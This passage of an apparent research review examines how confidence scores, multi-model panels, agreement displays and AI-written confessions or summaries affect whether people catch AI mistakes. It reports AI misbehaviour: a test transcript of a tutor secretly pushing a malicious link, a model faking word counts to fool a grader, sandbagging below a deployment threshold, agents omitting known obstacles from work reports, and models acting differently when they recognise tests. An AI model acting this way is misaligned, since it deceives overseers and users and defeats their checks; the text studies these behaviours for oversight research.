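Xu and colleagues call this overreliance, and much of it fits the usual definition. But it did not measurably lower accuracy. The 5.3-point increase in accuracy is compatible with anything from a small loss to a gain of nearly 13 points. Unaided people got four out of five of these questions wrong, so those who adopted a wrong suggestion were often replacing an answer that was already wrong.

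The display's effect seems to depend on the kind of question. Among 30 questions about long stories, the display changed the majority vote from wrong to right on ten and from right to wrong on one. A suggested answer gave readers something specific to look for in the text. Among 30 web-research questions, the display changed the vote from wrong to right on one and from right to wrong on eight. Xu and colleagues think people use suggestions as a shortcut when checking is tedious. This is weak evidence because there were so few questions, and because the average individual did slightly better on web research with the suggestions than without them.

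### Which answer comes first

Xu and colleagues also suspect that people settle on the first suggestion and give the second too little weight. In some of the cases where people failed to use a correct suggestion, the correct one was often listed second. This observation covers at most seven questions, four reasoning puzzles and three on graduate-level science.

The order of the answers may also have been informative. A model asked for its two most likely answers will tend to put the more likely one first, so a reader who knows this has good reason to prefer the first answer. An experiment could distinguish this reasoning from a habit of choosing the first option by showing the same two answers in both orders.

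Carro and colleagues reversed the order of the arguments in their debates. This stops a preference for one place in the order from favouring the correct side on average, but each participant still sees only one order and may be influenced by it. In a product, the program could shuffle the sampled answers and show how many samples gave each one, so that readers learn which answer was most common from the count rather than from its place in the list.

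### Confidence on deception tasks

Some questions in the study by Xu and colleagues asked whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. In one transcript, an AI tutor appeared to give gardening advice while secretly trying to get the user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini's confidence did not predict whether its judgments of these transcripts were right. Its AUROC was about 0.5, the same as guessing, compared with about 0.8 on a mixed set of questions.

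The researchers tried 39 versions of confidence, including sample agreement, and none did noticeably better. The evidence against sample agreement is weaker, though, because individual samples were available for only 30 of the 306 transcripts, while the result for stated confidence covers all 306. The researchers had chosen those 30 because the model was unusually unsure about them, which makes it harder for any score to separate right judgments from wrong ones.

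Recalibration can correct a score that is consistently too high or too low, but it can't help when the score is equally high for right and wrong answers. If a program used such a score to choose which of these transcripts people should read, it would in effect be choosing at random.

The kind of deception might be a better guide to whether a person or the AI should check a transcript. In one of the three sets, people caught assistants that tried to extract a researcher's email address but missed technical threats such as disguised links, while the AI caught the technical threats but missed the attempts to get the email address. A program that sent social manipulation to people and technical threats to the AI could use both strengths without knowing how confident the AI was. Xu and colleagues noticed this pattern after seeing the results, so it needs to be tested on new transcripts.

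### Why a good routing score can be a poor label

Sample agreement worked for routing because the researchers could compare how often the AI and people were right on sentences with low agreement. Someone who sees "60%" beside a verdict learns at most how often the AI is right. To use the score well, they would also have to know how often they are right about such sentences on their own, and few people do.

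Routing sentences to people by agreement score also leaves little variation in the scores they see. In the fact-checking study, the error rate was 39.5% for low-agreement sentences and 7.6% for the others. Every sentence that people had to judge had a confidence between 50% and 62%, so they saw nearly the same warning each time and couldn't use it to decide which verdicts to reject.

Showing the label on every sentence would avoid this problem but would not make people more accurate than the AI. When practised people judged all 1,918 sentences, those with AI help did better than those without, but were no more accurate than the AI alone.

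A label usually comes with the AI's verdict, while routing sends people the question without it. Routing helps because people and the AI make partly different mistakes. If people see the verdict and follow it, they repeat the AI's mistakes, so sending them the question helps less.

A score may be more useful when people can look further instead of having to choose an answer. Warren and colleagues let participants either use the AI's verdict or do more research. People used the verdict 62.6% of the time when its stated certainty was above 50% and 46.5% when it was below. They paid attention to the number, but it could not improve their decisions in this experiment because the researchers had made high and low certainty equally common among right and wrong verdicts. The experiment also had no comparison group that didn't see the number.

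People could easily misread a score in the same experiment. In one label, the AI judged a claim about windmills to be false "with 31% certainty". The figure came from the entropy of the model's word probabilities and was not the chance that the verdict was right. A reader who mistook it for that chance would conclude that the claim was probably true, the opposite of the AI's verdict.

None of these experiments tested an agreement score on its own, without a verdict or supporting text. People who saw only a note that the AI had checked a sentence many times and reached conflicting conclusions would have a reason to be careful, but no hint about which conclusion to accept.

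## Panels of AI advisers that agree or split

Someone who puts the same question to several AI systems can see how much they agree without a score. Tsuchiya and Baba studied whether people make better predictions with three or five AI advisers than with one, and what people do when the advisers disagree.

The researchers recruited 348 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing site, 260 of them for the comparison of panel sizes. Each person judged 50 real cases of one kind. Some predicted whether an American around 1994 earned more than $50,000 a year, using seven facts such as age, education and occupation. Others predicted whether a defendant in Florida would reoffend within two years, and the rest predicted whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their partner again. For each case, people gave their own answer, read each adviser's prediction and reasons in turn, and answered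 again.

The advisers were decision trees, not samples from one language model. A decision tree is a simple program that makes a prediction by asking a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person is over 40. The researchers trained many trees for each task, each on a different random selection from the same data. They kept 30 to 36 trees that got exactly 35 of the 50 cases right, or 70%. Trees with the same score can be wrong about different cases, so panels often split. GPT-4o then wrote the short explanation people read with each prediction, based on the three facts that had influenced the tree most.

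### More advisers or more agreement

Before any advice, people were right 64% of the time on average. On the income task, accuracy after advice was 73.7% for people with three advisers and 70.6% for people with one (p = 0.012). On the dating task, the medians were 68% with three advisers and 64% with one (p = 0.002). Panel size made no significant difference on the recidivism task. People with five advisers were not significantly more accurate than people with one on any task, although the difference on dating was close to significant (p = 0.064). Tsuchiya and Baba conclude that larger panels bring no additional benefit, but with about 30 people in each group, their study could easily have missed a small one.

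The number of advisers had no significant effect on the switch fraction either, but whether they agreed mattered much more. The table gives RAIR (taking good advice) and RSR (resisting bad advice) for panels of three. Both measures treat the majority's prediction as the advice.

| | Unanimous panel | Two-to-one panel |
|---|---|---|
| Income: took good advice | 90% | 46% |
| Income: resisted bad advice | 21% | 60% |
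| Recidivism: took good advice | 54% | 31% |
| Recidivism: resisted bad advice | 42% | 75% |
| Dating: took good advice | 59% | 37% |
| Dating: resisted bad advice | 32% | 65% |

All six differences are significant. Readers of three conflicting passages about Nobel laureates had shown the same pattern. Unanimity made people follow the panel more often whether it was right or wrong, so the benefit and harm largely cancelled out. When people had first disagreed with the majority, 57% of their final answers on income were right after unanimous advice and 51% after split advice. The figures were 53% and 47% on recidivism and 57% and 48% on dating, compared with 50% for random guessing on all three tasks.

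Seeing the advisers agree may not explain the whole difference, because the researchers did not choose which panels would agree. Trees tend to agree when a profile points clearly one way. If all three wrongly predict that a married manager with a degree earns more than $50,000, the profile would mislead most people too. Someone who first answered correctly may have been unsure, and might have changed their answer on the advice of just one tree. A cleaner test would show people the same wrong prediction about the same case, from either a panel that agrees or one that splits.

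Panels of five could split four to one or three to two. These are the results for income:

| | Five to none | Four to one | Three to two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took good advice | 99% | 80% | 31% |
| Resisted bad advice | 20% | 51% | 68% |

A lone dissenter lowered the switch fraction from 67% to 38% on the recidivism task and from 65% to 42% on the dating task. The drop on the income task, from 88% to 74%, was not significant. People's accuracy improved significantly after four-to-one advice on all three tasks, but not after three-to-two advice on any task. Tsuchiya and Baba think near-even splits confused people, and confidence fell after such splits on the income and recidivism tasks.

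The rates at which people resisted bad advice from five advisers are based on very few participants. When four of the five gave wrong advice on recidivism, participants resisted it 50% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 53 percentage points. Rates between 0% and 100% can vary that much only if at most ten of the 27 participants faced this situation. That is too few to show whether a lone dissenter helps people resist a wrong majority on that task.

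### What a vote is worth

Some of this behaviour makes sense, because agreement can be good evidence. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, analyse an idealised panel. The theorem in the title dates from the eighteenth century and concerns majority voting. It assumes that a question has two possible answers and that every adviser is right with the same probability, p, independently of the others. For three advisers with p = 0.7, there are four possible outcomes:

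| Advisers who are right | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.7³ | 34.3% |
| Two | 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 | 44.1% |
| One | 3 × 0.7 × 0.3² | 18.9% |
| None | 0.3³ | 2.7% |

The majority is right in the first two rows, which together make up 78.4% of cases. The advisers disagree in the middle two, which make up 63%, so a user would see dissent in most cases even though the majority is usually right.

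When the panel splits two to one, the majority is right in 44.1 of every 63 cases, which is 70%. A split panel is worth exactly as much as one adviser, because one vote on each side cancels out. When the panel is unanimous, it is right in 34.3 of every 37 cases, or 92.7%. In general, only the margin d between the two sides matters:

P(majority is right) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^d)

With five advisers, a three-to-two majority is again right 70% of the time. A four-to-one majority has a margin of three, so it is right 92.7% of the time, the same as three advisers who all agree. When all five agree, they are right 98.6% of the time.

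Three-to-two advice may also have failed to help because, according to the formula, such a majority gives no more information than one adviser, so even people who weren't confused would have had little to gain. Independent panels of five would split this way 44% of the time.

A user's own answer also counts as evidence. Suppose a person who is right 64% of the time disagrees with the panel, and their errors are independent of the panel's. A two-to-one majority is then right 57% of the time and a unanimous panel 88% of the time. The person should nearly always accept a unanimous panel's answer, but the choice hardly matters when the panel is split. On income, people switched to a unanimous panel's answer in 84% of disagreements and to a split panel's in 44%, which is close to this ideal. If people rarely resist unanimous bad advice, that may therefore result from accepting advice that is usually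 good.

### Why larger panels disagree more

Adding independent advisers who are right more often than not makes the majority more reliable, but it also makes dissent more common. For advisers who are each 70% accurate:

| Advisers | Majority is right | At least one dissents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | – |
| 3 | 78.4% | 63.0% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 83.0% |
| 7 | 87.4% | 91.7% |

Both columns approach 100% as the panel grows. Which one gets there faster depends on how accurate each adviser is:

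1. Dissent is absent only when all K advisers give the same answer. In a large panel this almost always means that they are all right, which has a probability of p^K. Each extra adviser multiplies this probability by p.
2. A wrong majority is most likely to be a narrow one, with about half of the advisers right and half wrong. Any particular arrangement of such votes has a probability of (√(p(1 − p)))^K. The number of arrangements grows roughly as 2^K, so the chance of a wrong majority shrinks roughly as (2√(p(1 − p)))^K.
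3. The smaller base shrinks faster, so dissent approaches certainty first if p < 2√(p(1 − p)). Squaring both sides gives p² < 4p(1 − p). Dividing by p gives p < 4(1 − p), which means p < 0.8.

At 70% accuracy, each extra adviser multiplies the chance of unanimity by about 0.70 and the chance of a wrong majority by about 0.92. At 90%, the factors are 0.90 and 0.60, so the chance of a wrong majority falls faster than the chance of unanimity. At exactly 80%, both factors are 0.80.

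If each adviser is less than 80% accurate, a large enough panel will disagree more often than its majority is right. At 70% accuracy, this starts with six advisers if a coin toss settles ties. At 80% or above, it never happens. Sasahara and colleagues mainly count a panel as divided only if each side has at least two votes. Under that definition, the threshold is still 80%, but at 70% accuracy the effect starts with 14 advisers.

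Dissent is normal even in an excellent panel. With 20 independent advisers who are each 90% accurate, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, yet at least two advisers dissent in 61% of cases. A user who expected good advisers to agree would doubt a lot of good advice. The boundary does not mark a point where showing a panel starts to mislead people, because a divided panel can still have a correct majority and Sasahara and colleagues did not test how people react.

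### How shared errors weaken agreement

A unanimous panel of three is right 92.7% of the time only if the advisers make their mistakes independently. Suppose that on some questions all three repeat the same answer, which is right 70% of the time, and that they answer the rest independently. Each adviser is still 70% accurate.

| Questions with a shared answer | Panel is unanimous | Unanimous panel is right | Majority is right overall |
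|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 92.7% | 78.4% |
| 20% | 50% | 83.5% | 76.7% |
| 50% | 69% | 76.1% | 74.2% |
| All | 100% | 70.0% | 70.0% |

When advisers share answers, they agree more often, but their agreement is less reliable. A user who sees three matching answers can't tell which row applies. This matters for language models because even those from different companies share many errors. In the third row, when a unanimous panel contradicts the person who is right 64% of the time, that person should expect the panel to be right 64% of the time, not 88%.

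A panel's majority answer can even be less reliable when the advisers agree than when they split. Sasahara and colleagues describe a panel of three in which all are right 50% of the time, exactly two are right 30% of the time, and all are wrong 20% of the time. Each adviser is again 70% accurate. When the advisers agree, they are right in 50 of every 70 cases, or about 71%, but when they split, the majority is always right. The example is artificial, but correlated errors also made unanimous mistakes far more common in simulated panels. With 14 advisers who were each 70% accurate, strong correlation raised the chance that all were wrong from about one in 20 million to one in 66.

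The income results suggest that unanimous panels were weaker evidence than the independent model implies. If the panels had been right in 88% of their disagreements with people, about 82% of the final answers would have been right, given the published rates at which people took good advice and resisted bad advice, but only 57% were. The trees may have shared errors because they learned from the same data. People's own answers were also more accurate than usual in these cases, so a panel that contradicted them was more likely to be wrong. The other two tasks show no such gap.

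Repeated samples from one model can be independent of each other on a given question, and the formulas then hold exactly. In that case, p is the model's chance of answering that question correctly, not its average accuracy. If p is below 50%, drawing more samples makes the majority more likely to be wrong. A model that gives the same answer every time it is asked a question, whether right or wrong, belongs in the last row of the table.

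### Following the evidence or giving in to pressure

People may conform to a panel because they think the majority is more likely to be right (informational conformity) or because disagreeing with a group feels uncomfortable (normative conformity). Tsuchiya and Baba's participants gave both reasons. One wrote that "the majority seemed more correct, so I followed it", and another felt they "had to go along".

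Most participants reported little pressure, and the average rating among those with three or five advisers was between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. In a second study with 88 new people, Tsuchiya and Baba gave each of three advisers a human face, a name and a conversational style. If social pressure were the main influence, this should have made people conform more. The human features had no significant effect on accuracy or reliance, although one person said the third adviser, William, "felt a bit pushy". Again, the groups were small enough that the study could have missed a modest effect.

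Pressure to conform may matter more when the AI systems talk with the user. *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024) compared discussions with different numbers of AI agents. Groups of agents moved people's opinions further than a single agent did, and people felt more pressure, especially when the agents disagreed with them.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, varied how agreement developed during a conversation. Their 127 participants each discussed one factual statement and one question of values with three GPT-4o agents. After each of four rounds, they rated their opinion on a 100-point scale and their confidence. The agents took sides according to the participant's own starting view:

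- In the majority group, all three agents opposed the participant throughout.
- In the minority group, one agent opposed the participant and two supported them throughout.
- In the spreading group, one agent opposed the participant at first, a second joined it in the third round, and the last joined in the fourth.

Unanimous opposition changed opinions on the factual statements fastest and most. Lee and Lee describe the change as smallest in the minority group, but their published regression implies it was smallest in the spreading group, with average shifts of about 31 points for the majority group, 24 for the minority group and 18 for the spreading group. Differences on questions of values were smaller and less consistent.

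These shifts include movement in either direction. Of the 41 people who faced unanimous opposition on a factual statement, 10 moved towards the agents, 7 became more sure of their original view and 24 went back and forth. In a longer paper on the same experiment, *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*, Lee and Lee distinguish compliance (going along with others) from conversion (a real change of belief). Unanimous opposition seems to have made people waver more often than it converted them.

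Confidence also depended on how agreement developed. In the middle rounds, confidence rose more among people who faced unanimous opposition than among those who faced one dissenter. It rose later in the spreading group but ended higher than in the minority group. Lee and Lee suggest that a growing majority can feel like accumulating evidence even when the agents have no new information. But some participants found the agents' unexplained changes of position suspicious, and some dismissed the two agents that supported them as "yes-men".

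The experiment measured how far opinions moved, not whether they became more accurate, so it can't separate appropriate reliance from overreliance. The design also determined which side each agent took, so their agreement was not evidence that they were right. Participants seem to have cared whether agreement was meaningful, because many judged the agents by whether they sounded independent. Lee and Lee recommend that interfaces show whether agents use the same sources.

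### Agreement that says nothing about correctness

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) measured how uninformative agreement affects people's decisions. They asked 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars whether the asking prices in 16 German listings were reasonable. GPT-5.1 had judged each listing three times, from the photographs, from the technical details and from both. All participants saw the verdict based on both, and half also saw the other two. The design resembles a display of sampled answers because all three verdicts came from the same model.

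The researchers chose the listings so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time, whether or not the partial verdicts agreed. Agreement was therefore no help in deciding whether to accept the overall verdict.

| | Overall verdict only | Partial verdicts also shown |
|---|---|---|
| Partial verdicts agree: accepted right advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Partial verdicts agree: rejected wrong advice | 37.5% | 25.0% |
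| Partial verdicts conflict: accepted right advice | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Partial verdicts conflict: rejected wrong advice | 46.2% | 46.7% |

When the partial verdicts agreed, showing them made people accept the overall verdict more often, whether that verdict was right or wrong. Showing them had almost no effect when they conflicted.

The display still raised accuracy by 3.8 percentage points on the listings where the partial verdicts agreed, simply because the AI was usually right. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate AI, the gain would disappear once the AI's error rate reached about 42%. Across all listings, the 2.2-point gain was not significant.

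These participants had reason to trust agreement, because in ordinary use it often predicts correctness. Nobody told them that this experiment was different, and they never learned which of their answers were right. The experiment shows that the habit of trusting agreement persists even when agreement doesn't predict correctness.

The lack of any response to conflict is harder to explain, since split panels had made Tsuchiya and Baba's participants much less willing to switch. Unlike in that study, GPT-5.1 gave an overall verdict even when its partial verdicts conflicted, which may have made the conflict look settled. GPT-5.1 also tended to judge prices reasonable from the photographs, so people may not have taken that side of a conflict seriously.

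Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the partial verdicts only when they conflict. This would avoid showing users uninformative agreement, but those who learned the rule could take a missing display as a sign of agreement. It would also help little if people ignored the conflicts, as they did here.

### When an AI confirms the user's own mistake

A user who has already chosen an answer may count it as a vote alongside the advisers' answers. Gor, Sung and colleagues observed this in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), which studied 23 experienced players in nine teams at two quiz tournaments. Each team agreed on an answer, then saw answers from two AI teammates, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and gave a final answer. The AI systems came from an open competition and used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

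The teams used this help well overall. Their first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. Always picking the better of the two AI answers would have been right 77.6% of the time. When both AIs gave the same correct answer, teams switched to it 82% of the time. When the AIs disagreed, teams switched only 45% of the time, even if one of them was right.

Agreement also caused the worst failures. Teams with a wrong first answer failed to adopt a correct AI answer in 3.9% of cases overall, but in 64.5% of cases when one AI confirmed their wrong answer. When both AIs agreed on a wrong answer, teams gave up a correct answer for it in over 10% of cases, compared with 1.7% overall.

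The first pattern, which Gor and colleagues call confirmation bias, may just be teams sensibly following the majority. A team whose answer matched one AI's had two votes against one. Quiz questions have many possible wrong answers, so players and AIs working independently would seldom make the same mistake, and a match is usually good evidence that the answer is right. The 64.5% covers only cases where the shared answer was wrong. To show bias, the researchers would also have to report how often answers that matched one AI's were right.

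The tournaments can't establish causes, because nobody assigned the AI answers at random. An author watched recordings and noted the reasons teams gave for changing their answers. Every change the author attributed to AI agreement was correct, which is hard to reconcile with the cases where two AIs misled a team.

When an AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team sometimes corrected itself by comparing the AIs' evidence. In one round, an AI called Magicarp gave the same answer as the players, with 95% confidence. The other AI gave a different answer with 80% confidence, but its explanation cited the wording of the question. One player said they trusted that citation more, and the team switched to the right answer. Across the tournaments, teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. Confidence scores helped much less, and decisions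 that relied on them were right only 52.3% of the time.

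## Self-reports and side-by-side answers built by AI companies

Researchers built most of the displays described so far for experiments. AI companies have also trained models to report their own failings and released products that compare one model's work with another's. Their publications explain how these systems work but contain little evidence about whether the systems help users catch mistakes.

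### How OpenAI trains a model to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to make a model report when it has broken instructions or taken shortcuts. The report, which OpenAI calls a confession, is a second text that the model writes after its answer. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking as follows:

1. The model answers a request. Training rewards the answer for many qualities at once, such as correctness, helpfulness and style.
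2. A system message, which is an instruction from the software rather than the user, asks for a confession.
3. The model lists the explicit and implicit instructions that its answer should have followed. It then judges whether the answer followed each one and notes anything that was uncertain or ambiguous.
4. A second model scores the confession on whether the list is complete, the judgments are accurate and the notes cover the real uncertainties.
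5. This score affects only the training of confessions. The model loses no reward for its answer by admitting that it cheated.

In one example, a user asked for a letter from a famous chef, with sentences that alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model didn't count reliably, but it wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, which could fool a grader that was also bad at counting. In its confession, it marked the word-count instruction as broken and noted that the first sentence did not appear to have 12 words.

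The scoring model can be fooled too, so it isn't obvious why training should produce honest confessions. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that honesty is usually the easier way to earn the reward. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming problem properly and a 50% chance of tricking the grader. Cheating then earns more reward on average. When the model writes its confession, denying the cheating might again succeed 50% of the time. But the model can prove an admission by pointing to the trick in the code. If the scoring model accepts such proof more than 50% of the time, admitting the cheating earns more reward on average than denying it.

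OpenAI tested this by using a weak model to grade both the answers and the confessions on word-count tasks. During training, the grader got worse at spotting answers that broke the instructions, because the model was learning to trick it. But the confessions became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly every violation.

One objection, raised on the LessWrong forum page *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, is that this reasoning covers only admissions. If a confession claims that there are no problems, or that the worst one is some harmless detail, checking it is as hard as checking the whole answer. This matters for users because a clean report is the most likely to stop them from checking.

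### Violations that the confessions missed

OpenAI tested the trained model on tasks designed to provoke cheating, broken instructions, invented facts and other bad behaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to admit it in 4.4% of all cases. The share of violations it failed to admit depends on how often it broke instructions. That share would be 22% if it broke them in 20% of cases, and about 9% if it broke them in 50%.

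A clean report would still be informative. If 20% of all answers contained a violation, at least 5% of those with clean reports would contain one, and somewhat more if the model also confessed to violations it had not committed.

OpenAI found that almost all the missed violations occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not realise it had made a mistake. This eases concerns about deliberate deception, but it doesn't reassure someone who needs to know whether an answer is true. In the chicken example, a model that had learned the wrong temperature would list "give a safe temperature" as an instruction and mark it as followed. The scoring model has no answer key, so it might accept this, and the cook would then read in the report that the temperature was safe.

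The notes on uncertainty might help if the model had hesitated between 63 °C and 74 °C. But Barak and colleagues point out that a model might answer the questions in the confession form honestly and still leave out a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

Barak and colleagues later analysed a somewhat improved version, comparing confessions before and after training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, because most of those confessions were already right. But when the model had behaved badly, it was much more likely after training to report that the behaviour broke an instruction, instead of saying it was unsure whether the behaviour had occurred.

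Results seemed to get worse on one test, in which the model was told that developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. This gave the model a reason to fail on purpose. In most of the apparent failures to confess, it admitted submitting wrong answers but did not explicitly say it did so to stay below the limit. A reader of such a confession would know not to use the answers but might mistake sabotage for lack of ability.

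Neither of these two OpenAI publications describes a product that shows confessions to users. The company calls the work a proof of concept and presents confessions mainly as a tool for monitoring models during training and use. It reports no experiment on how users would respond to them, including whether a long list of instructions marked as followed would lead users to think the whole answer had been checked.

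### Obstacles missing from a model's account of its work

Users read an AI agent's summary of its finished work, but that summary can leave out something important. Suppose someone asks an agent to compare this year's sales with last year's, but last year's file is missing. The agent estimates the old figures from a presentation and delivers a neat table. If its summary doesn't mention the missing file, the user has no reason to doubt last year's figures.

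OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that the two new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work in two tests. They scored about the same as the older model on most other alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. They took fewer improper actions than the older model in simulated workplace tasks.

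Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, gives the corresponding finding from OpenAI's safety report, that the models were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". Unlike most of the missed confessions, these omissions involved known obstacles, so the models had the information that the user needed.

This may be why the instructions OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. Users of other software built on the same models may not get this benefit unless its developers add similar instructions.

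The tests may understate the problem if models behave better when they recognise a test. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor, and Mowshowitz expects test results to become more misleading as this continues. The same concern applies to confessions, because OpenAI measured their accuracy on artificial tasks.

### Microsoft and Perplexity

Microsoft's Researcher, an agent in Copilot, writes reports from the web and a company's own documents. It has two modes that use models from different companies. In the first, Critique, an OpenAI GPT model writes a draft and Anthropic's Claude then revises it to improve its structure, completeness and citations. Microsoft says this happens before the user receives the report, and mentions no way for the user to read Claude's objections. According to Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent*, Critique runs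 by default when an organisation has enabled Anthropic's models, so many users may get it without choosing it.

In the second mode, called Model Council, GPT and Claude research the same question at the same time. Microsoft gives the user both full reports and a summary of where they agree, where they differ and what appears in only one. Microsoft doesn't name the model that writes the summary in its instructions. It released both modes through an early-access programme for experimental features.

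Perplexity, a company that makes an AI search engine, has a feature called Model Council. Castellano's *What is Model Council?*, a help article for subscribers, explains that three models, such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answer the question. A "synthesizer model" then reviews their answers and writes a single answer that shows where they agree and differ.

| | Use of the critique or disagreement | What the company describes showing | Who writes the comparison |
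|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's confessions | Monitors the model | No display for users | – |
| Microsoft's Critique | Revises the report | The revised report | – |
| Microsoft's Model Council | Informs the user | Both reports and a summary | Microsoft doesn't name the model |
| Perplexity's Model Council | Shapes the answer and informs the user | A combined answer that notes differences | A synthesizer model |

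### What users lose when the critique is hidden

A critique that users don't see can help people who would never have read it, but hiding it can also remove a warning that a careful user would have acted on. In a hypothetical example, a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong. A critique model objects to 50 of the wrong answers and, because it invents flaws, to 100 of the right ones. The first model then revises all 150 answers, correcting 40 of the wrong ones but making 10 of the right ones wrong.

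The table shows how many wrong answers remain if the user accepts every answer, and how many remain if the user looks up every answer that comes with a critique.

| | User accepts everything | User looks up answers with a critique |
|---|---|---|
| Critique shown, answer not revised | 100 | 50 |
| Answer revised, critique hidden | 70 | 70 (no critiques to follow up) |
| Answer revised, critique shown | 70 | 50 |

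Revision helps trusting users by removing 30 errors, but careful users do better with a visible critique, which helps them find the 10 errors that the revision failed to fix and the 10 that it introduced.

Revising the answer and showing the critique seems best for both, but revision makes the critique a weaker warning. Before revision, 50 of the 150 criticised answers are wrong, so the user finds one error for every three look-ups. Afterwards only 20 are wrong, and the user needs seven or eight look-ups to find each error. Users might reasonably stop checking, or reject a corrected answer because of a fault it no longer has. Showing only the objections that the revision did not settle could reduce this problem, although a model would have to decide which those were.

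A reviser can also drop a valid objection, as the AAAI-26 review system did for some planted errors. In Researcher, Claude might question a figure that stays in the final report, and the user would never know about the objection.

### Trusting the summary of a disagreement

A model that summarises a disagreement can overlook a conflict, invent one or make a serious one sound minor. Suppose the cook gets instructions from two models to heat the chicken to 74 °C and from a third to heat it to 63 °C. The summary could report this accurately, or it could read "the models agree on using a thermometer but differ slightly on temperature", which is true but omits that 63 °C is unsafe.

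Microsoft's Model Council keeps both reports, so users can check the summary against them. But people who choose a summary to avoid reading two long reports may not read them afterwards. They are most likely to check the differences described in the summary, so they may not notice a conflict that is missing from it.

Perplexity's synthesizer is meant to both report the differences between answers and resolve them in a combined answer. Readers who want a quick answer may accept the resolution and ignore the differences, as people in the used-car experiment seemed to do.

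The choice of summariser could also matter. If one of the competing models writes the comparison, it may favour its own answer. Using a model that took no part avoids this. Neither choice helps if the research agents all relied on the same mistaken web page.

### A better benchmark score is not evidence about users

Microsoft has published results for Critique's reports on DRACO, a set of 100 complex research tasks in ten fields, with reports scored for accuracy, completeness and objectivity. According to the company's blog post *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), Researcher with Critique scored 7.0 points (13.88%) higher than Perplexity's Deep Research running on Claude Opus 4.6, the best system in the original DRACO paper. These figures imply scores of about 57 and 50.

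The standard error was 1.9 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But the comparison was between two companies' products, so it doesn't show how much of the gap came from Critique. Researcher might have beaten Perplexity without it. Microsoft would have to compare Researcher's reports with and without Claude's review to measure Critique's effect. Microsoft also tested its own product but took the other systems' scores from the earlier paper.

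*Microsoft adds multi-model AI to Copilot Researcher, raising accuracy stakes* (2026), a news report, quotes the company as saying that the largest improvement was in the breadth and depth of analysis, at 3.33 points. A report can become broader and deeper while keeping a wrong figure, and the added detail may make that figure more convincing.

None of these Microsoft and Perplexity publications reports whether users catch more errors or make better decisions. Microsoft says Critique makes reports "easier to trust" and suggests that Model Council lets people choose an output more confidently. Neither would help if people became equally confident in right and wrong reports, as they often did in the experiments with explanations.

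Companies can collect better evidence from ordinary use. OpenAI measured how often programmers changed their code after a comment from its code reviewer. Microsoft could record how often people open the full reports after reading about a disagreement, and whether they correct the disputed point. It would still need some reports with known errors to tell whether those corrections were right.
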